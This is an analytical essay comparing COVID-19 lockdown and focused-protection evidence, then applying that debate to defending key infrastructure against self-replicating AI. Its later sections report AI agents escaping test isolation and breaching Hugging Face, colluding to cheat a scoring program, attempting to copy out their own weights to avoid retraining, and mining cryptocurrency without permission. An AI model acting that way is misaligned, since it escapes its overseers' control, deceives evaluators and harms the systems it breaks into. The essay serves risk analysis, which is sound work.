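Norway, Denmark and Finland resemble Sweden in income, health care and household size, so they are a better comparison than Italy. But Sweden probably began with more infections than they did. Stockholm's schools had their winter break in the last week of February 2020, and many families went skiing in northern Italy while the virus was spreading there. Part of Sweden's higher death rate may therefore reflect bad luck and slow detection rather than differences in restrictions.

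Sweden's neighbors kept their death rates low without a year of strict lockdown. They closed quickly in March 2020, when they had few infections, and reopened in stages from April. For much of that autumn, Norway and Finland had lighter rules than Sweden on Oxford University's index of government restrictions. This fits the Memorandum's claim that countries with few infections can live with fewer restrictions. However, these were small, rich countries with plenty of space and high trust in government, and Britain or the United States might not have done the same as easily.

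### The Swedish commission's verdict

Melin's commission published its final report on 25 February 2022. The report faulted Sweden's initial response but concluded that the country was right not to lock down. That day, Bloomberg News' *Swedish Covid Inquiry Finds Fault With Nation’s Initial Response* (2022) accurately reported the first finding, and Medical Xpress' *Sweden right not to lockdown for COVID* (2022) accurately reported the second.

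Sweden's Coronavirus Commission concluded in its *Summary* (2022) that relying on voluntary advice was "fundamentally correct" because it left people with more personal freedom than in many other countries. The commissioners also approved of keeping schools open for younger children, but they thought Sweden's measures were too few and came too late. They thought the government should have temporarily closed restaurants, shopping centers, hairdressers, swimming pools and other indoor meeting places in mid-March 2020, restricted entry to the country, and later recommended masks indoors and on public transport.

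On older people, they wrote that Sweden had relied on a belief that it could protect those at high risk, which soon proved to be "more of a hope than a plan of action". Without a workable plan, they said, the government should have done more to slow the virus among everyone, and should have designed its general measures on the assumption that protection might fail. This is close to the Memorandum's argument, and it comes from a body that favored voluntary measures.

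Sweden's Coronavirus Commission also faulted the government for not acting in October 2020. On 8 October, four days after the Declaration was signed, ministers received information suggesting that the autumn would be worse than the Public Health Agency's worst-case scenario. The commission thought they should have immediately introduced and planned further restrictions. Its *Summary* (2021) records that its second report had already criticized the "slowness of response".

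However, the commissioners were closer to Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya on long lockdowns. They were not convinced that extended or repeated mandatory lockdowns were necessary in a new epidemic. They pointed out that many countries with such lockdowns had fared much worse than Sweden, that only a very extreme threat could justify so great a loss of freedom, and that the public might not accept the rules for long. The first reason is the weakest. Governments often locked down because they already had severe outbreaks, so a high death toll in those countries does not mean that lockdown achieved little. The commissioners concluded only that the effect of lockdowns was highly uncertain.

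### Florida and California

Florida came closer than Sweden to the Declaration's policy for low-risk people. On 25 September 2020, Governor Ron DeSantis lifted statewide limits on restaurants, bars and other businesses and suspended local fines for not wearing a mask. He had held a public discussion with Bhattacharya and Kulldorff the day before. Florida also required schools to offer classes in person from August. California kept many businesses restricted, issued new stay-at-home orders in December, and taught most of its students remotely until spring.

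A fair comparison must account for age, because about 21 percent of Floridians were 65 or older, compared with 15 percent of Californians. If people of the same age had been equally likely to die in both states, Florida would have had about 30 percent more deaths per resident than California. This assumes people aged 65 and over accounted for 81 percent of deaths, the national share cited earlier. The last column below divides Florida's rate by 1.3 to make it roughly comparable with California's.

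| Period | California, deaths per 100,000 | Florida, deaths per 100,000 | Florida, roughly adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pandemic to March 2021 | 148 | 155 | 119 |
| July to October 2021 | 22 | 101 | 78 |

Before vaccines had reached most adults, Florida did better than California after adjusting for age. This is some of the best evidence for the Declaration's position. Critics had warned that reopening so fully before a winter wave would lead to disaster, but that winter Florida fared no worse than California, which had some of the strictest rules in the country.

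The comparison between Florida and California cannot show that Florida had found a way to separate older people from a circulating virus. Many Floridians stayed careful after the rules ended, and the state had no large program of hotel rooms or paid leave for older workers. Florida's warm winter also let people spend more time outdoors. California's worst outbreak struck Los Angeles, where legal restrictions did little to protect the many low-paid workers who lived in crowded homes and could not work remotely.

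The result reversed in the summer of 2021, when the Delta variant spread and Florida's age-adjusted death rate was more than three times California's. Differences in vaccination probably explain only part of this, since the share of fully vaccinated residents was only a few percentage points lower in Florida at the start of July. Delta also spread through the South in the hottest months, when people gathered in air-conditioned rooms, and Florida had fewer precautions in place. The gap was much smaller the following winter. Which state looks better depends on the start and end dates of the comparison.

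In a 2023 paper in *The Lancet*, Bollyky and colleagues compared all 50 US states from January 2020 to July 2022, which reduces the influence of any one state's weather or housing. They adjusted for age and other illnesses. States with more protective mandates tended to have fewer infections, but there was no clear link between mandates and death rates. States with higher vaccination rates had fewer infections and deaths. States with more poverty, less education and less trust between residents did worse. Stricter states did not have weaker economic growth overall, but restaurant closures were associated with lower employment, and some mandates were associated with lower math scores. These results don't match what advocates of either focused protection or broad suppression would have predicted. They are correlations, and states that adopted mandates also differed in other ways.

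### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its report on political decisions in November 2025. Hallett took evidence from ministers, officials and scientists, and studied their emails and messages. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on the report's publication, she summarized the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late".

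Hallett rejected the criticism that the four governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March 2020, because by then they had clear advice that infections would otherwise cause an unacceptable number of deaths. But she blamed them for leaving themselves no alternative. On 16 March, the UK government had advised people to avoid unnecessary contact and to isolate with their households if they had symptoms. She found that if this advice had come earlier, when there were fewer infections, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. She also criticized all four governments for entering lockdown without a plan for leaving it and for giving too little thought to its effect on children and vulnerable people.

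The findings of the Inquiry's chair, Hallett, about autumn 2020 are the most relevant to the two October letters. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened England's second lockdown, which began on 5 November, or possibly avoided it. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had heard arguments against such a step on 20 September from scientists including Gupta and the Oxford epidemiologist Carl Heneghan. The BBC reported that the Inquiry blamed Johnson's indecision for allowing the virus to keep spreading. Hallett called it "inexcusable" to repeat the spring's mistakes, since the governments by then had more tests, better data and ample warning.

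Comparisons within the United Kingdom partly support Hallett. Scotland used strict local measures early that autumn, its cases grew more slowly, and it avoided a national lockdown until winter. Wales imposed a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October, almost three weeks after advisers had recommended further restrictions. Cases soon rose again, and from August to December Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations. Hallett attributed this to failed local restrictions and to relaxing other measures too quickly. The Welsh result also points to a limit of circuit breakers, which lower infections for a while but soon have to be repeated unless something else holds R below 1. The Alpha variant pushed all four nations back into strict lockdowns that winter.

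### The dispute over 23,000 deaths

The report's most quoted figure is that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, or 48 percent of first-wave deaths. It comes from a model by Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London.

If infections fall at the same rate after a lockdown whenever it begins, total deaths are roughly proportional to the number of people infected when it starts. In early March, infections were doubling about every three or four days. At that pace they would quadruple in a week, so locking down a week earlier would prevent about three quarters of the deaths. The estimated 48 percent reduction corresponds to only about one doubling in that week, which implies that growth had already slowed, as one would expect after the advice of 16 March.

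Some researchers think it had slowed even more. In a 2021 paper in *Biometrics*, the statistician Simon Wood worked backward from the dates of deaths and concluded that infections in England were probably already falling before 23 March. If he was right, the legal order made less difference than Knock and colleagues estimated, although earlier voluntary distancing might still have saved many lives.

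In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Johnston (2026) reported for the broadcaster GB News that Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modeling as settled fact. Britain's statistics regulator also asked the Inquiry about the 23,000 figure. Connah replied for the Inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the body of the report explained the uncertainty in such models, but he accepted that the Inquiry had not made this clear enough elsewhere. He added that the paper by Knock and colleagues had not made clear that it accounted for voluntary restrictions in the week before lockdown. He maintained that the main finding stood because the evidence as a whole supported an earlier lockdown.

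UnHerd (2025) raised a broader objection, citing a study in *Health Economics* that found no lower excess deaths in countries that locked down earlier. It also noted that Imperial College modelers had predicted an unprecedented loss of life in Sweden without a lockdown. The Swedish forecast was badly wrong, but such projections usually assume that people keep meeting as usual while deaths rise, and Swedes did not. The finding about timing is a more serious challenge, but the same calendar date can fall early in one country's epidemic and late in another's, and governments facing the fastest growth had the most reason to act first.

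The figure also covers only the period up to 1 July. People saved in the spring could still have caught the virus in the autumn, so how many would have lived to be vaccinated depends on what the government did next. Christina Pagel, a health researcher at University College London who supported stronger measures, read the report as showing that Britain could have largely avoided its second wave. That would have required the government to act early and then keep infections down for several more months.

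### Whitty's evidence on the Declaration

Hallett's statement and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's short summary do not discuss the Declaration, though she asked about it in person. On 22 November 2023, Chris Whitty told the Inquiry that the proposal was "flawed at multiple levels" and that its authors were "just wrong, straightforwardly". He said he rarely spoke that way about distinguished academics.

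Most of Whitty's reasons were the ones in the Memorandum, but he added an example about identifying vulnerable people. Johnson, who was 55, became severely ill with COVID-19 in April 2020, and Whitty thought no shielding program would have included him. One case cannot show how often such a program would miss people.

Hallett then asked whether focused protection might have bought time for vaccines, so that vulnerable people would not have had to isolate for long. Whitty granted that someone could argue for it if a vaccine was known to be about six months away, but asked why they would not then wait and reach immunity with the vaccine. His answer leaves out the harm that restrictions cause during the wait. Whitty was also defending advice he had given at the time, so he was not an independent judge of the dispute. Gupta continued to reject national lockdown in her evidence.

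### Congress and New Zealand

The US House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic reached almost the opposite conclusion from Hallett's. Its final report, published by the Republican majority in December 2024, drew on two years of hearings, interviews and documents. Bhattacharya and Kulldorff were among the witnesses. The majority concluded that long lockdowns had done immense harm to the economy and to Americans' mental and physical health, especially among the young, and that governments should have given priority to protecting the most vulnerable. It also condemned New York's March 2020 order that nursing homes accept patients who had been infected.

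That condemnation fits the Declaration's case for better protection in care homes, which the Memorandum also supported. On the Declaration's wider claim, the subcommittee had good evidence of harm but did not estimate how many people would have died if low-risk Americans had gone back to normal life in 2020. Democratic members disputed many of the findings in their own report. Because the parties wrote separate conclusions, those conclusions deserve less weight on this question than the inquiry's documents.

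New Zealand held its inquiry in two phases. The chair of the first, the epidemiologist Tony Blakely, told the Science Media Centre (2024) that commissioners had met 1,600 people and received 13,000 submissions. They found that elimination had prevented many deaths and kept hospitals from being overwhelmed, but that the government had not prepared well enough to move on from it. Fewer people died in New Zealand in 2020 than in 2019, partly because closed borders and distancing also kept out influenza. An island country that closed its borders early could achieve this more easily than Britain could have in October 2020, when infections were already widespread.

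The second phase, which had new commissioners, covered February 2021 to October 2022. *Covid-19 Inquiry finds government’s response slow, but balanced* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the commissioners judged the government's decisions considered and appropriate, but found that parts of the response had lagged. One of their 24 recommendations is that a future government should present elimination as temporary from the start (Science Media Centre, *Covid inquiry phase two*).

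Politicians on both sides said the inquiry supported them. Simeon Brown, the health minister, told RNZ (2026) that the previous government could have ended restrictions earlier and spent less on economic stimulus, and that New Zealanders were still paying for its choices. Chris Lynch Media's *Peters says COVID inquiry vindicates critics of mandates and lockdowns* quotes Chris Hipkins, the Labour leader and a minister during the pandemic, as saying the inquiry had found the response robust. These claims are partly compatible, since a country can be right to eliminate a virus before vaccination and still keep its restrictions too long afterward.

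### Later books on the dispute

Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee made the most prominent academic case for the Declaration's side in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They focus less on defending focused protection than on why experts refused to debate it. They argue that officials and scientists adopted measures that earlier pandemic plans had treated with skepticism, paid too little attention to costs, and treated reasonable critics as dangerous. Their evidence includes Collins's call for a "take down" of the Declaration.

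In its 2019 guidance on pandemic influenza, the World Health Organization rated the evidence for most social restrictions as weak and advised against border closures, contact tracing and quarantining exposed people as general measures. Defenders of suppression answer that this advice was about influenza. People with influenza infect others sooner, which leaves less time to trace contacts, so a measure that fails against influenza may work against COVID-19. South Korea's early results with tracing support this argument. The guidance was still a good reason to ask for evidence before imposing long restrictions.

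Macedo and Lee also compare American states. They find that before vaccines, states with longer stay-at-home orders did not have lower COVID-19 death rates, and that Republican states began to do worse only once vaccines were available. Florida and California follow the same pattern. Critics object that such comparisons cannot isolate the orders' effect. New York and New Jersey had thousands of deaths in the spring of 2020 from infections that occurred before their governments acted, and those deaths raise the totals for states that later became strict. Orders also last longer where outbreaks are worse. Bollyky and colleagues' finding that mandates were associated with fewer infections is another reason for doubt. The book's evidence is stronger on the quality of the debate than on how many lives restrictions saved.

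Kulldorff and Bhattacharya have continued to defend the Declaration. In early 2026, Brownstone Institute's *Own a Piece of History* announced a 750-page book edited by them, *The Great Barrington Declaration: Documents, Defenses, and Disputations*. Brownstone is a think tank that opposed mask and vaccine mandates, and its founder helped organize the meeting in Great Barrington. Bhattacharya has long argued that the Declaration was not radical, because it described how the world had dealt with respiratory pandemics for a century before 2020. He is right that governments did not close whole economies during the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. But they also did not keep older people away from the virus while it spread among everyone else, so those pandemics are not examples of focused protection working.

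## Spreading AI and proposals to protect key systems

Governments may one day face a choice about AI similar to the one they faced about COVID-19 in 2020. Some AI researchers worry about spreading AI, meaning an AI system that nobody can reliably recall and that runs on, or copies itself to, computers its operators did not authorize. A government could try to suppress such a system everywhere, or it could accept some spread and concentrate on protecting key systems, the computer systems whose failure or takeover would cause severe harm, such as those running power, water, finance or weapons.

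Running on many computers isn't enough to make an AI system a spreading AI. As Vox points out, Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centers, but their developers chose those computers and can switch the models off. Ordinary computer worms copy themselves from one machine to the next and can be very hard to recall, but they follow instructions a person wrote in advance. A spreading AI could work out for itself how to enter a machine its makers had never seen.

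### What a spreading AI would need

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, described the danger in 2024 as "rogue replication". Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, credit METR with treating AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. (An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands on a computer.)

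Such an agent would first need to rent computers or break into them. To run there, it would usually have to copy over the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the software that operates it. One model that Air and colleagues tested takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two data-center processors.

The agent would also need resources to keep running. Air and colleagues put the rent for the single processor that a smaller model needs at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month, so each copy would need an income or somebody else's machine. An experimental agent may already have found a way to make money. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a December 2025 study by scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, who said their agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without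 permission. Finally, the AI would have to survive attempts to remove it, by hiding or by copying itself faster than people delete the copies.

People could also release a spreading AI on purpose. That would be easier than for one of the most advanced models to escape, because developers guard those models' weights, while anyone can download an "open-weight" model.

### How far the test results go

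The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on the separate skills they would need to replicate on their own. Success rates on these tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that the improvement occurred only in controlled, simplified environments. The tests simulate outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers. AISI reasons that a model that fails some of the tests probably can't replicate on its own, but does not claim that a model that passes them all can. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers.

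The scores also depend on how many tries a model gets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50 percent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time can reach 50 percent by that measure. A real agent might get ten attempts at some obstacles and only one at others, such as a bank's fraud check.

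Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. They told agents to break into a test server through a deliberately placed flaw, copy a model and its software onto it, and start the copy. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered requests.

| Model doing the work | Model copied | Success when the agent did not refuse | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
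| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The highest figure, 81 percent, measures how often a model installed a separate open-weight model, rather than a copy of itself. Claude and GPT models did this because they run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

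These targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had a single known type of flaw and no defensive software, and the researchers gave the agent the target's address. Every target had processors powerful enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought a company with even moderate monitoring would notice 100 gigabytes crossing its network.

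But a low success rate might not stop the spread. At 19 percent, a copy must try a little more than five similar targets, on average, to make one new copy. Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes and that companies typically take 10 days to detect an intrusion. A copy that stayed hidden that long could make at least 240 attempts. The shortage of suitable machines is therefore a greater obstacle than the failure rate, and Air and colleagues also suspect that finding them is the main bottleneck.

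Smaller models could run on many more machines. In the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at badly secured household devices such as cheap Android TV boxes. They split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 boxes that cost about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens, or pieces of words, per second. At that speed, a 50,000-token task would take about a day and a half. They expect the number of such systems to take days to double.

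They tested copying separately, on eight simulated devices without password protection. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server, from which it installed a much smaller model on each device, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Models small enough for the devices could not complete the sequence. Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small self-copying models might follow soon after.

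Outside experts broadly agreed that AI models will self-replicate. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed this would happen in the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey, who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, also expects self-replicating models but thinks they will mainly make existing kinds of attack cheaper.

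Cheaper attacks could still be harder to stop. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues showed why on a test network at the University of Toronto, with a worm that devises a separate attack for each machine and runs its model on the machines it has taken over. Defenders can stop an ordinary worm by repairing the flaw it exploits, but this one can look for another flaw.

### The incidents of 2026

These experiments measure whether an AI can spread when told to, not how likely it is to try without instructions. By the end of 2025, AISI had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts, but researchers had provoked related behavior. In one experiment that Air and colleagues recount, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in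 the control condition.

In the best-known incident, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

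For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, used an unauthorized message board between 7 and 13 July. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats.

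OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the evaluation. That explanation doesn't require the agents to have wanted to survive or escape. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" for this reason, saying it misleadingly compares agents to people. The motive may matter little to defenders, since an agent that takes over computers to raise its test score does the same damage as one that does so to avoid deletion. METR had already observed agents routinely cheating on its hardest tasks, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how such habits could lead an agent to seize computing power inside an AI company.

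The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments.

The agents ran code on computers they had no permission to use, which is part of the definition of a spreading AI. But OpenAI contained them after discovering them, and the published accounts describe a break-in that left no self-sustaining copies running elsewhere. As of late November 2026, there was no publicly known case of an AI that had spread and could not be recalled. Such a case could still have been missed, since even OpenAI took days to notice its own agents.

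Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which an agent wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email but never ran them. After outages that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. Investigators and the companies instead found a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a faulty router installation, according to IBTimes UK. Such confusion could delay the response to an AI that really was spreading, or trigger a response when there was no such AI.

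### Suppressing spread everywhere

Suppression is easiest before a system leaves its developer's computers. After the July attack, OpenAI planned tighter network restrictions, regular security tests, monitoring of the reasoning models write as they work, and a central team for incidents. OpenAI also concluded in its technical report that safeguards it already used for public products would have detected the attack. But Air and colleagues note that Anthropic, which once treated a model's ability to replicate as a trigger for stricter safeguards, stopped doing so in 2026, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

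Some policy researchers want governments to restrict computing power as well, by tracking advanced chips and stopping smuggling, much as they control nuclear material. This could limit the spread of models that need data-center processors, but it would do little against a model that runs on television boxes. The case for it therefore weakens as small models improve.

Once copies of an AI have spread, defenders have to find and remove them. Large file transfers and unusual processor use could reveal a copy, but ordinary AI companies produce the same signs. Defenders also can't delete every copy of an open-weight model, because many people hold it legally, so they can only remove the copies running where they should not be.

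Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that disrupted much of the internet in 2016, gives some idea of how fast infections can be removed. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) cites results showing that 92 percent of infections disappeared within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, compared with 74 percent when nobody notified the customers. If removal proceeds at a steady rate, infections halve about every four days with quarantine and every seven days without it. Quarantine would therefore shrink a population of copies that doubles every five days, but not one that doubles every three. Zhou and Freeman's estimate of "days" covers both cases. Mirai was easy to remove, because restarting a device cleared it until the next infection.

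In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, Vermeer considers what a government could do if such efforts failed and an AI that had spread around the world posed an imminent catastrophic threat. He examines three options: a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools used against the rogue system. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) summarizes his conclusion that none is reliable and that each could do enormous damage. The first two would disable many of the power, water and financial systems that a government would most want to save.

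Suppression on this scale also needs cooperation between countries, because a copy removed in one can return from another. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack became a central need because it shaped the international response. A government that blames a rival state for an AI's attack may lose the cooperation it needs to remove the AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) call for governments and developers to prepare before an emergency, including by building security into systems from the start.

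### Protecting key systems

The second response allows that removal may never be finished. Operators of key systems would keep them off the public internet where possible, repair their flaws, and practice running them without the affected computers. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also published by RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to national AI strategy.

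Manual operation has worked before. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, technicians drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. They needed equipment with manual controls and enough people who knew how to use them, and both become scarcer as companies automate. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and other countries advised operators that use AI in industrial control systems to keep people in charge and prepare for the AI to fail. Their guidance mainly concerns AI that operators install themselves, but the same preparations would help against an AI that breaks in.

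Isolation is less certain to work. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that the company had tried to isolate, knowing that it was testing hacking ability. A power station is easier to isolate because it can do without most internet connections, but it still needs software updates and visits from maintenance contractors.

Developers can help by giving defenders early access to models that are good at finding software flaws. OpenAI's Daybreak program is meant to give defenders wider access and looser restrictions for cybersecurity work. A head start helps only if operators can install fixes before attackers get similar models. Water utilities and hospitals often run old equipment that they can't easily take offline, and many cheap household devices never receive updates. Early access could protect a well-run bank while leaving millions of television boxes vulnerable to malware.

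Zhou and Freeman come closest to accepting permanent spread. They want to make systems harder for self-copying AI to enter, but also to prepare for a world in which it is "here to stay". They propose this alongside efforts to limit spread, and Jackson's case for resilience is also compatible with such efforts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, emphasizes prevention. He warned in September 2026 that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and he called for slower development, stronger safeguards and more international cooperation.

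A government that replaced suppression with protection would stop trying to remove copies from ordinary computers and spend the money on key systems instead. That policy would resemble focused protection more closely than the combined approach Zhou and Freeman favor does.

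## Which assumptions protecting key systems would share with focused protection

A government that protected key systems instead of suppressing a spreading AI would make much the same assumptions as Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya. It would have to know which systems to protect, keep them separate from infected computers, and tolerate what happened elsewhere until the danger passed. The evidence comes from ordinary hacking, computer viruses and software failures, and the people who gathered it did not compare it with focused protection. The judgments below about what would be easier or harder with AI are therefore inferences.

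### Listing the key systems in advance

Focused protection assumed that governments could tell who was vulnerable, and age did predict death from COVID-19 well. Protecting key systems depends even more on a complete list, because the failure of one overlooked computer system can disable many others that depend on it, whereas overlooking one vulnerable person puts one person at risk.

The outage of 19 July 2024 shows how easily a list of key systems could miss one. CrowdStrike, which sells software that protects computers from hackers, sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows crash. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, yet it caused major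 disruption at hospitals and airlines. The disruption was so great partly because large organizations that run important services are typical customers for this kind of software. A government drawing up a list the week before would have included hospitals, but probably not an update file from one of their security suppliers. This outage was an accident, but an AI that took over such a supplier could reach all of its customers at once.

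Official advice now treats finding these dependencies as a large part of the work. *CI Fortify* (2026), cybersecurity guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its foreign partners, tells operators to identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver a critical service and then record every connection to them. It lists shared services that are easy to overlook, such as the servers that check passwords, store backups and synchronize clocks. If a power station's control room relies on an office server for logins, cutting the link to the office may lock out the engineers. The guidance recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may not reveal every dependency.

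Listing key systems is probably harder than listing people at high risk, because a system can acquire a new dependency whenever its operator changes a supplier or installs an update, whereas a person's date of birth never changes. But operators can look for dependencies by disconnecting a system for a day and seeing what stops working.

### Separating key systems from everything else

The Declaration assumed that vulnerable people could avoid the virus and still get the help they needed. Shared homes and visiting carers made this difficult. Protecting key systems would similarly assume that they could keep working without the connections an AI could use to enter. Many of them depend on industrial control systems, the computers that open valves, switch circuits and run turbines. These are often connected to the office networks that operators use for email and billing.

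Sean McGurk, a former US Homeland Security official, told FedScoop that there were on average about 11 direct connections between office networks and control-system networks, some as minor as a shared printer. That evidence is old, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) found a similar problem more recently when it searched for intruders at an infrastructure organization, at the organization's invitation. It found no intruders, but an ordinary user account on an office computer could connect directly to the control-system network. The machines that should have been the only way in lacked the extra security such gateways need. One inspection cannot show how common these faults are, though the US Coast Guard had found several of them in similar inspections elsewhere.

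An attack in Poland in December 2025 shows that keeping a system off the public internet may not be enough. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), by the country's computer emergency team, reconstructs how attackers reached a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people:

1. They entered a wind farm's network through a firewall that was reachable from the internet.
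2. There they found a mobile router connected to a private network, which the regional grid operator used to communicate with energy sites.
3. The private network let any connected device contact any other, so the attackers scanned it and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password.
4. They used the controller to enter the plant's own network and spent a week exploring it.
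5. On 29 December they shut down the steam turbine and a water treatment system.

The plant's controller was vulnerable even though it was not exposed to the internet, because the plant and the wind farm shared a private network with the wrong settings. CERT Polska found that operators in Poland commonly used the same settings, and believes they are widespread in other countries too.

The Australian Signals Directorate considers physical isolation, in which vital systems share no active equipment such as switches or routers with other networks, the most effective protection. But the agency accepts that this may not be feasible for operators that depend on internet services or have sites spread over a wide area. These operators have to send encrypted data over telephone companies' lines, which the agency tells them to treat as "untrusted and potentially hostile".

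Separation is probably easier for a power station than for a family, because the operator can rebuild the network and decide who may connect. It is harder for a bank or a payment system, whose service is largely exchanging messages with outsiders. Operators can also check directly whether the separation works. Researchers could not remove shielding to measure its effect, so *The impact of shielding on COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths* compared England's 2020 epidemic with a simulated one, using the health records of 24 million patients.

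### Keeping leakage low while the AI spreads

Shielding had to keep infections from leaking through to protected people while the virus was common outside. In the model by Smith and colleagues, leakage raised deaths sharply, but partial shielding still saved many people because deaths added up one person at a time. Partial protection of computer systems may be much less useful if one breach is enough to cause a catastrophe.

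Suppose there are 100 key systems, each with a 1 percent chance of a breach in a given year, and a breach of one does not affect the chance of a breach elsewhere. The chance that all 100 escape is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 37 percent. The chance of at least one breach is therefore:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

| Yearly chance of a breach for each system | At least one breach among 100 systems in a year | At least one breach in ten years |
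|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

If each of the 100 systems has a 1 percent risk of being breached in a year, an average of 99 get through the year safely. A shielding program that kept 99 percent of vulnerable people safe would be a great success. But the chance of at least one breach among the 100 systems is 63 percent, which would be intolerable if any one of them controlled weapons that could kill millions. The risk would also grow as the AI spread, since more copies could make more attempts. If ten times as many attempts raised each system's yearly risk from 0.1 to 1 percent, the chance of at least one breach in a year would rise from 10 to 63 percent.

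The calculation assumes that breaches are independent, but real systems often share weaknesses. In the Polish attacks, each compromised wind farm substation used the same make of firewall, which was reachable from the internet and didn't require a second login step. If all 100 systems shared one flaw and an AI had a 1 percent chance of finding it, the chance of any breach would be only 1 percent, but if the AI found the flaw, every system would fail together.

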